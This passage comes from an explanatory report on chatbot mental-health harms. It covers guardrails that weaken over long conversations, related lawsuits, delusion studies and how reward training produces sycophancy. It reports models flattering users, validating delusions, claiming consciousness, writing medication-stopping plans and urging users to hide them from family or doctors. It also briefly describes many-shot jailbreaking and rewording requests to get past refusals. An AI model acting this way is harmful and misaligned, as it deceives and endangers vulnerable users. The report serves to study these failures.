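They also provide little evidence about long relationships. The simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used to compare methods lasted at most five turns, whereas Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT ran to over a million words. A model might avoid flattering a user for five turns but start doing so after five hundred, especially if it has instructions to be a devoted companion. The company that builds the companion app writes those instructions and can change them without retraining the model.

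## Why have guardrails failed in long conversations?

Over a long conversation, a chatbot's earlier replies can lead it to depart from its safety training, and warning signs can accumulate without anyone acting on them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work less reliably in long exchanges. Later experiments found this decline in some models, but others became more careful as the same troubling conversation went on, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

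### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI gave the example of someone who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI said this can happen because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, note in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI published this explanation on the day they sued the company.

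"Degrade" is a slightly misleading word, because a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters. Unless the company switches models partway, the same model writes the first reply and the thousandth. But the text it reads before replying changes, and by the thousandth reply that text includes hundreds of its own messages.

OpenAI also described gaps unrelated to conversation length. Its classifiers had underrated some content, so it was adjusting their thresholds. It also admitted that its first safeguards had focused on acute self-harm and left out other kinds of distress. For example, if someone who hadn't slept for two nights said he was invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it. Adjusting a threshold wouldn't help if the classifier isn't designed to detect mania.

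### How earlier messages take over

Before each reply, a language model reads as much of the conversation as fits in its context window, the most text it can process at once. It adapts to patterns in that text without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. This lets a chatbot pick up a user's vocabulary or keep a story consistent, but it can also lead the chatbot to adopt a delusion. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the beginning of a conversation. Some models now accept over a million tokens. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) argue in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that the delusions chatbots sustain could not have taken their present form without this growth.

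Research on jailbreaks provides some of the best evidence that context can outweigh safety training. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of a forbidden behaviour, and the model becomes more likely to copy it as the number of examples grows. Weeks of chatbot replies that agree with a user in distress could have a similar effect, even though the user isn't trying to get around the guardrails.

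Mehta, Moore and Anthis (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, modelled how people and chatbots influence each other's delusional statements over a conversation. People had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on people lasted longer. Over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier output on its later output. In-context learning would produce this pattern, although this kind of statistical model can't easily rule out other causes, such as an unchanging topic. Lyu and colleagues found a similar tendency on a much smaller scale, when a short harmful passage inside a refusal led to more harmful text.

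### Short tests, single messages and separate chats

Another explanation is that companies tested their models mostly on short exchanges. The Raines' lawyers cite two scores for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. In tests about self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when each test was a single question and 73.5% when OpenAI tested it over several turns. The multi-turn test may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o's safety training may have relied on short exchanges too, giving it little practice at changing course late in a conversation, but test scores can't establish that.

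Academic tests had the same limitation. Nicholls and colleagues found that earlier multi-turn studies typically stopped after 8 to 20 turns. Longer tests are now appearing. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages and measures 16 kinds of behaviour, but it has no results for two of them at the greatest lengths because none of the samples had enough history.

Filters can also miss a danger that only becomes clear over several messages. A question about a medicine may be harmless by itself but alarming after a week of despairing messages. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said the company switched sensitive conversations to other models "on a per-message basis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system therefore makes a new decision for each message, though it may still read the earlier ones. The best evidence that wider context helps a filter comes from work on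 misuse. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and answer together, resisted attacks on weapons questions better than separate filters for each did. The same seems likely for self-harm, but this result doesn't prove it.

Risk can also spread across separate chats. A person may express suicidal intent in one chat, then make an ordinary-looking request the next day in a new chat that lacks that history. OpenAI confirmed in May 2026 that this can hide important warning signs. Outside researchers have struggled to study the problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of two versions of ChatGPT, could not test the effect of memory across chats, which its researchers suspect helps reinforce delusions. Memory could reduce or increase the risk, depending on whether the chatbot treats what it remembers as a warning or as an established fact.

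Guardrails would also fail more often in long conversations even if they did not weaken over time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 replies, at random. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 2% in a conversation with 20 replies and about 86% in one with 2,000. According to the Raines' complaint, Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. At that rate, ChatGPT would write 2,000 replies in about a week. A safeguard that performs well in a short test can therefore be inadequate for the heaviest users.

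### Three lawsuits

Complaints present one side's allegations, but they can still help locate a failure, especially where the company agrees with part of the account in its reply.

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April, but the system never stopped a conversation.

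OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the product. The Decoder reported that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selected excerpts and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, because a model that repeatedly directs a user to seek help and also gives dangerous answers would fit the pattern OpenAI described in August.

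If the family's figures are right, the classifier often detected the danger, but no effective intervention followed. It gave 181 of the flagged messages a confidence above 50% and 23 of them a confidence above 90%, so even a system that acted only on the highest scores would have had 23 chances to intervene. OpenAI's August statement mentions human review only for threats against other people, so there may have been nobody for the classifier to alert. The classifier itself failed on the last photograph Adam uploaded, which the family says it rated at 0% for self-harm risk despite months of earlier conversation indicating that he was at risk.

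The complaint also blames a rule that it says OpenAI introduced in May 2024. Under the rule, which allegedly replaced flat refusals to discuss self-harm, ChatGPT should let users feel heard and should not "change or quit the conversation". There are good reasons for such a rule, since Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting someone off can amount to abandonment. But the rule also makes long conversations about suicide more likely, so the model has to be reliable in the conditions where OpenAI says its safeguards are weaker.

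The failure in the case of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, is easier to identify. His mother and stepfather allege that GPT-4o advised him on combining drugs without warning him that the combination could be fatal. OpenAI told Scripps News that ChatGPT initially declined to give any guidance on substance abuse but gave advice after further prompts, and that this version is no longer available. By OpenAI's account, refusal training failed, because the model later helped with a subject it had first refused. Any output filter that was running also let the advice through. The case is weaker evidence that the length of the conversation contributed, since rewording a request can get past a refusal within a few messages.

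In *Doe v. OpenAI*, an automated safeguard acted before the alleged failure. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the complaint at length. The plaintiff alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, to believe that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. In August 2025, an automated system flagged him for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and closed his account. The next day, an employee reviewed the account, decided that closing it was a mistake and restored it.

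In November, she told OpenAI that he was stalking her and using ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

If this account is correct, human review failed, possibly because the classifier flagged the wrong danger. A reviewer who looked for a weapons plot and found none could reasonably call the flag a mistake, and overlook a man who is delusional and fixated on particular people. However, the complaint also mentions a chat titled "Violence list expansion", which makes the decision harder to understand. The case combines both kinds of harm, because the conversation allegedly deepened the man's delusions and then helped him harass someone else.

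### Watching a guardrail weaken

*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, describes tests of five characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot platform. Four posed as therapists and one as a psychiatrist. A researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant, and had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

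Two of the five characters dropped their early cautions and offered plans for coming off the drug. When the tester first suggested stopping, at the 48th message, one of the therapists asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later it praised the tester's bravery. At the 68th message it was cautious again and recommended a doctor's guidance, but by the 97th it was proposing a schedule for stopping. When the tester mentioned that the psychiatrist favoured the drug, the therapist character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character stayed cautious until about the 149th message.

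The brief return to caution suggests that a guardrail doesn't weaken steadily as a conversation grows. The wording of each message matters too, and the tester sounded more determined over time. Hengesbach and Winters ran each conversation only once and didn't put the later requests to a character in a fresh chat, so their test can't separate the effects of length and persistence. They do quote an Anthropic researcher who said in an interview that, as a conversation grows, "what is natural is swayed by what's already been said".

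Nicholls and colleagues, from the City University of New York and King's College London, designed an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversation history. One of the researchers had a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming to be conscious and helping him collect evidence.

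The researchers then gave this history to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side. They sent every model twelve worrying messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, and sent four more with the full history. In one message, for instance, Lee asked for help hiding his beliefs from a clinician, and in another he proposed to cut off his family. People with psychology training rated 195 of the 200 replies from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and safe behaviour, without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers excluded the other five replies because the test message had revealed that it was a test.

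The table shows each model's average ratings and how they changed as the delusional history grew. Lower risk ratings and higher safety ratings are better.

| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No statistically clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
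| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. It denied being conscious when it had no history, but with the full history it answered as Anima and called itself an emergent mind. Grok had less room to get worse, since it already scored 1.65 without any history.

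With the full history, Claude typically stopped the exchange, said it was not a conscious being, admitted that it had been wrong to encourage the delusion, and directed Lee to people who could help. For Claude and GPT-5.2, a longer history seems to have been useful evidence that Lee was ill. In a few of its replies to the full history, however, Claude accepted parts of the delusion while arguing against acting on them.

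### What the comparison can and can't tell us

The experiment is good evidence that the failure lies partly in the models. Nicholls and colleagues tested all five models through APIs, without a custom system prompt or the consumer app. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 therefore probably reflects changes to OpenAI's models and not only better filters around them. By the removal test, those changes look more like a repair than a guardrail.

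A model can follow a narrow safety rule while the larger problem remains. When Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication, every model advised him to consult a prescriber. But GPT-4o, given the full history, also accepted his claim that the medication dulled his perception of the simulation, and suggested keeping a log of what he perceived without it. A filter for advice to stop medication might well pass that answer. Gemini often did something similar, confirming a delusion while discouraging the dangerous act that followed from it. Nicholls and colleagues argue that this compromise can't work for long, because the act may seem reasonable to someone who accepts the premise.

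They suggest that models trained on general values may resist a delusional story better than models trained on lists of forbidden behaviour. This is plausible, but their results give it little support. OpenAI trains its models with detailed guides to good and bad responses in sensitive conversations, yet GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude.

The experiment measures the effect of a delusional history, not of length alone, because the longer history was also more extreme and no model received 116 turns of harmless conversation for comparison. Each model usually gave only one reply to each message, although five repeats of one Grok reply and one Claude reply were largely consistent. All the histories came from a single role-played case. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the small number of models and the loosely controlled script. It also objects that the study didn't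 treat AI itself as an object of the delusion, but this seems overstated, since Lee's chatbot claimed to be conscious and he came to depend on it.

Shorter tests also suggest that models respond more reliably to obvious danger than to hints. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a model that had offered help to a suicidal simulated user kept offering it with growing urgency for the rest of a 12-turn conversation. But all the models did badly when another simulated user gradually asked for help forming a cult, presented as a commune or retreat. If the danger never becomes explicit, the model may never have a reason to intervene.

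Even a persistent intervention can be superficial. In one conversation in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ChatGPT-5 repeatedly urged a simulated user to get help. The user finally claimed to be calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at hospital, while continuing to type. ChatGPT-5 responded positively to each development, following a crisis script without pointing out that the story made little sense.

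### OpenAI's first repairs

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the new version of GPT-5 with the August version on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The share of answers that OpenAI's automatic graders rated acceptable rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

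The largest gains are probably somewhat inflated. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these evaluations around cases its existing models were getting wrong. Those models score low on such tests almost by design, so the next version can improve a lot on them without improving as much in general. The share of failing answers fell by about 89% on the psychosis and mania test, while OpenAI estimated a smaller but still substantial fall of 65% in real ChatGPT traffic.

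Clinicians also preferred the new model, though OpenAI had them compare it with GPT-4o. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer about psychosis and other serious conditions. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no model could satisfy all of them.

OpenAI measured reliability of over 95% in long conversations that it chose because they were likely to cause failures. If that result holds outside the company's tests, long conversations don't necessarily make safety training fail. The result also agrees with what Nicholls and colleagues later found in GPT-5.2, which came two generations later.

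### What a small failure rate means

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At least one news report, heise's *ChatGPT*, incorrectly described this figure as a share of conversations. OpenAI separately puts the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts at 0.05%.

The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time was about 1.2 million people. If the chatbot responded properly to 99% of them for the whole week, the other 12,000 would each receive at least one bad answer. If it responded properly to 99.9%, 1,200 people a week would still receive one.

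These failure rates are invented. OpenAI's 95% shouldn't be applied to all 1.2 million people, because it comes from unusually difficult conversations. OpenAI also warns that its detection picks up some people who are not at risk. Most bad answers presumably don't lead to an injury, and many of these people would be in danger even without chatbots. But bad answers probably aren't spread evenly across users. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day has many more chances to receive one, and may have fewer other people to ask.

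### Carrying a warning into the next chat

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which carry warning signs from earlier chats into later ones. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a single conversation. The table shows how much ChatGPT's rate of safe responses improved in OpenAI's own tests.

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
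| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These figures are improvements over earlier performance, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting points. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% safe responses, or from 60% to 90%. Because a safe-response rate can't exceed 100%, the starting point for suicide and self-harm within one conversation was at most about 67%. For GPT-5.5 Instant across conversations, it was at most about 72%. If the figures are percentage points, these maximums are even lower.

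By OpenAI's own measure, its models were failing at least a quarter of these suicide and self-harm tests before the update, months after it had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. Both results can be true because the tests were different and the newer ones were meant to be hard. But they show how much a reliability figure depends on which conversations the company chooses to test.

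The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone for as long as the summary lasts. However, users in OpenAI's tests showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

A safety summary adds a warning to the model's context, which influences its next reply through the same mechanism that can make long conversations dangerous. The warning should help a model that would respond badly only because it lacks the history. It may help much less with a model like GPT-4o, which had Lee's entire history in its context and still joined in the delusion.

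The summaries also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Allan Brooks's month-long exchange with ChatGPT might never have triggered one.

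## Why do chatbots agree with users, and can a filter stop it?

Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because developers train them on human approval, and people like answers that take their side. A filter can catch some dangerous results of this tendency, such as a plan for stopping a prescribed drug. But it will miss much of the rest, because an agreeable answer usually breaks no rule and does harm only when the user is wrong. Newer training has reduced sycophancy in some models but has not eliminated it.

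### How approval turns into agreement

Developers can't have people rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so they usually collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then rates the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. If the human raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference along with their preference for clear and accurate answers.

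Suppose a man plans to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for an opinion. Answer A calls the plan brave, and answer B warns that he could lose everything. In this invented example, 60 of 100 raters prefer A. A common type of reward model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

To predict a 60% preference, the two scores must differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

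Training then raises the model's expected score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty and π₀ the original probability of an answer, the optimal odds of giving A instead of B are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\, e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of the flattering answer become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model now gives that answer 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the warning. With β at 1, the figure would be only 60%, but such a strong penalty would also limit the improvements that developers want. Real training mixes many questions and several rewards, so the effect is rarely this simple, but training can still turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

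Human approval probably isn't the only reason chatbots agree with users. In *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients* (Frances and Angel, 2025), the software engineer Justin Angel points out that models also learn language from texts full of flattery and deference. On that view, a model has already learned to please people before anyone rates its answers, and the ratings make it do so more often.

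### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

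OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

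A fairly small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while an agreeable one scores 0.5 and 0.8. The candid answer has the higher total, 0.64 to 0.56, when user ratings count for 20% of the score, but the agreeable answer leads by 0.62 to 0.58 when they count for 40%.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, probably because it told them what they wanted to hear. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

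OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help somewhat, but users can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that misleads them.

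In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested, often because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, as Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* notes. The protests show that some people were strongly attached to the model, but they are weak evidence of what most users wanted, because people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to complain.

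### Advice from 11 models

Sycophancy extends beyond OpenAI and one bad update. In the *Science* study *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several developers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The researchers used three datasets. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, with replies from professional columnists or Reddit users. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that all of these posters did, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

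The 49% is easy to misread. On the advice questions, the study reports that models endorsed the user's action at a rate 48% higher than humans did, but its chart labels this as a difference from a human rate of 39%. The 48% therefore appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. A 48% relative increase would give only about 58%.

The endorsement rates for advice and harmful actions also leave out answers that took no clear side, which made up over two-thirds of the typical model's answers. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting lead to the same conclusion. The Reddit result is harder to interpret because a model that answered at random would also side with the poster half the time. The result could reflect poor judgement as well as a tendency to please users.

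The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists the models tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 4 Scout. All date from August 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current chatbots. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, months before the notorious update, so withdrawing that update probably removed an extreme form of sycophancy and left the ordinary form in place.

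### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

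The table shows how much the supportive version changed average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical version.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
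| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic test. There, people who had talked to the supportive version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

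The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to create. They measured intentions after one session, and nobody knows whether the participants went on to treat their friends worse.

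Simple changes to how the advice was presented didn't help. A friendly tone had no more effect on people's judgement of the dispute than a machine-like one. When participants believed the advice came from an AI, they trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. This is good evidence that a label reminding users they are talking to software won't protect them from sycophantic advice, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

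### Warmth and accuracy

Tone may have had little effect in that experiment because the researchers kept each answer's verdict the same. Training a model to sound friendlier can change its verdicts too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten replies.

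All five became less accurate. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's summary reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user also expressed emotion. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

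Further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so extra training alone didn't cause the warm models' errors. But the researchers compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals. If GPT-4o softened some of the facts when it rewrote the others, the models may have learned inaccuracy from those examples. Companies with more elaborate training may also be able to avoid the tradeoff between warmth and accuracy.

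The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and they mostly kept their scores in general knowledge and mathematics. A company that checked only those things would have found almost nothing wrong. The refusals still worked as intended, but the new fault had little to do with the requests they covered.

### The Bowen Wan lawsuit

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy from the age of 14. She died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI that October. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan, which no doctor had approved, for stopping her seizure medicine. They also say it told her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it.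 The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

Wan had learned she would lose her job at Amazon, and with job interviews ahead, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* review of more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT. As she cut the dose, she described confusion, lost time and feelings like those of her earlier seizures. She expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, and the chatbot reportedly told her "absolutely not to worry". According to the complaint, it said in her last exchange that a headache wasn't dangerous and was part of her brain's recovery.

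No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used an older model and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. Business Standard (2026) links the case to the *Science* and *Nature* studies but rightly says that neither study proves sycophancy caused her death.

If the family's account is right, a filter could have stopped part of what happened. A schedule for giving up a prescribed drug is a recognisable kind of text, and OpenAI could forbid its chatbot to write one without a doctor's involvement. The lawsuit points out that OpenAI's rulebook for its models treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the complaint says. This is a strong argument as far as the schedule is concerned.

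The reassurance is much harder to filter. Telling someone not to worry about a headache is often good advice, but the same sentence could be disastrous for another user. It was allegedly dangerous for Wan because she had epilepsy, had nearly stopped her medicine and was describing what might have been seizures. A filter that checked only the answer would find nothing forbidden in it. Blocking all such reassurance would affect many people, since OpenAI says that over 300 million a week ask ChatGPT about health. If a filter wrongly blocked an answer for 1% of them, that would be over 3 million people a week, and some might mistake a harmless symptom for an emergency.

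The family also proposes a cruder guardrail. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ChatGPT'nin yanlış yönlendirmesi sonucu nöbet geçirerek ölen kadının ebeveynleri OpenAI'a dava açtı*, Wan's parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI lacked suitable safeguards for conversations in Chinese, which she used. They argue that the company could have answered each of her messages with a warning that ChatGPT is not a licensed doctor. Such a warning would be easy to add and would work in any language. But someone who sends well over a thousand messages a week would probably stop noticing it, and it can't do much when the same reply advises hiding the plan from a doctor.

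### What a filter would need to know

A filter that looked only for agreement with the user's claims would miss some sycophantic replies. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I think I did something wrong", and a model that replies, "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's statement but tells them what they probably want to hear.

Software can detect open approval fairly well. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4o could reliably separate answers that clearly endorsed an action from those that clearly didn't, but it was unreliable at telling implied approval from neutrality. Sycophancy can also consist of leaving something out, which a filter that looks for forbidden sentences can't detect. The supportive answers in the experiments were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view.

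Most agreement is also deserved. To block only undeserved agreement, a filter has to determine whether the user is right, which makes it a second adviser checking the first. This could work quite well in medicine. A second model that read the whole conversation could check whether a user had reduced or stopped a vital drug and was reporting new symptoms, and doctors largely agree on how it should respond. A second model would be much less useful in a quarrel between sisters, where nobody outside the family knows the facts and the model may have the same bias as the chatbot.

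Detectors of this kind seem more useful before release. A company can use one to count how often a new model endorses bad behaviour across thousands of test cases, and then change the model. A few errors matter little across that many cases. OpenAI had no such test for its launches in April 2025, and said afterwards it was adding one.

### What reduces sycophancy

The system prompt is the quickest thing to change. OpenAI used it for its first emergency repair but published no figure for how much this helped. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, instructions alone made GPT-4o either supportive or critical. But the critical version was instructed to treat people's conduct as unacceptable, and a chatbot that always disapproves is no better a judge than one that always approves. It is much harder to write an instruction that makes a model take the right side than one that simply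 changes which side it takes.

Retraining can do more. Frances and Angel say that training on examples of polite disagreement reduces sycophancy by 10% to 100%, and that the habit carries over to other topics, though no method removes sycophancy completely. That range is too wide to predict much about any particular model, and it is based on research from 2023.

Measured improvements in newer models are smaller. Anthropic halved sycophancy in relationship guidance, which is one of the better results. In work by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents found methods that closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect score. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4o on delusions, but a model can learn to recognise psychosis and still take a user's side in an argument with a flatmate.

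Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. They leave open whether this would preserve both qualities. Keeping both seems a better aim than making chatbots cold, which would also take away the warmth that lonely or frightened people value.

Users would probably accept a more candid chatbot, though they would like it less. In the live-chat experiment, people rated the supportive version's answers 0.46 points, or about 9%, higher. The critical version must therefore have scored around 5 out of 7, even though it had instructions to side against the user. A model that criticised people only when they deserved it might well do better. But a company comparing two versions would still find that the flattering one scored higher on quality, trust and intention to return, and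 companies can choose which version to release based on differences this small.

### A fault of training or a choice?

OpenAI appears to have made the model it withdrew in April 2025 sycophantic by accident. The company combined changes that had each looked beneficial, and the result surprised it. The other developers' models were sycophantic too, which suggests that sycophancy is a common side effect of training.

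However, people chose what the training rewarded. OpenAI decided to add users' ratings to the training reward, had no launch test for sycophancy, and released the update despite its testers' doubts. In August, it restored GPT-4o to paying users. It had a respectable reason, since many people valued the model and had lost it without much warning. But OpenAI had already explained publicly how an earlier version of the model went wrong, so the model's agreeableness was known when the company decided to keep selling it.

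Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because users return to chatbots that agree with them. The April episode is mixed evidence for this. OpenAI was embarrassed by the extreme flattery and withdrew it within days, but kept offering the milder kind until 2026. Competition may therefore remove the flattery that users notice and leave the kind they mistake for good advice. Participants in the *Science* study often described the supportive model as fair, honest or objective.

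The company that trains a model shares this choice with the companies that build apps on it. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three unmodified models to be warm, accuracy often fell, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than after retraining. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in another. Even if a developer spends months making a model more candid, the maker of a companion app could undo part of that work with a paragraph of instructions.

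## Does the design of the product drive the harm?

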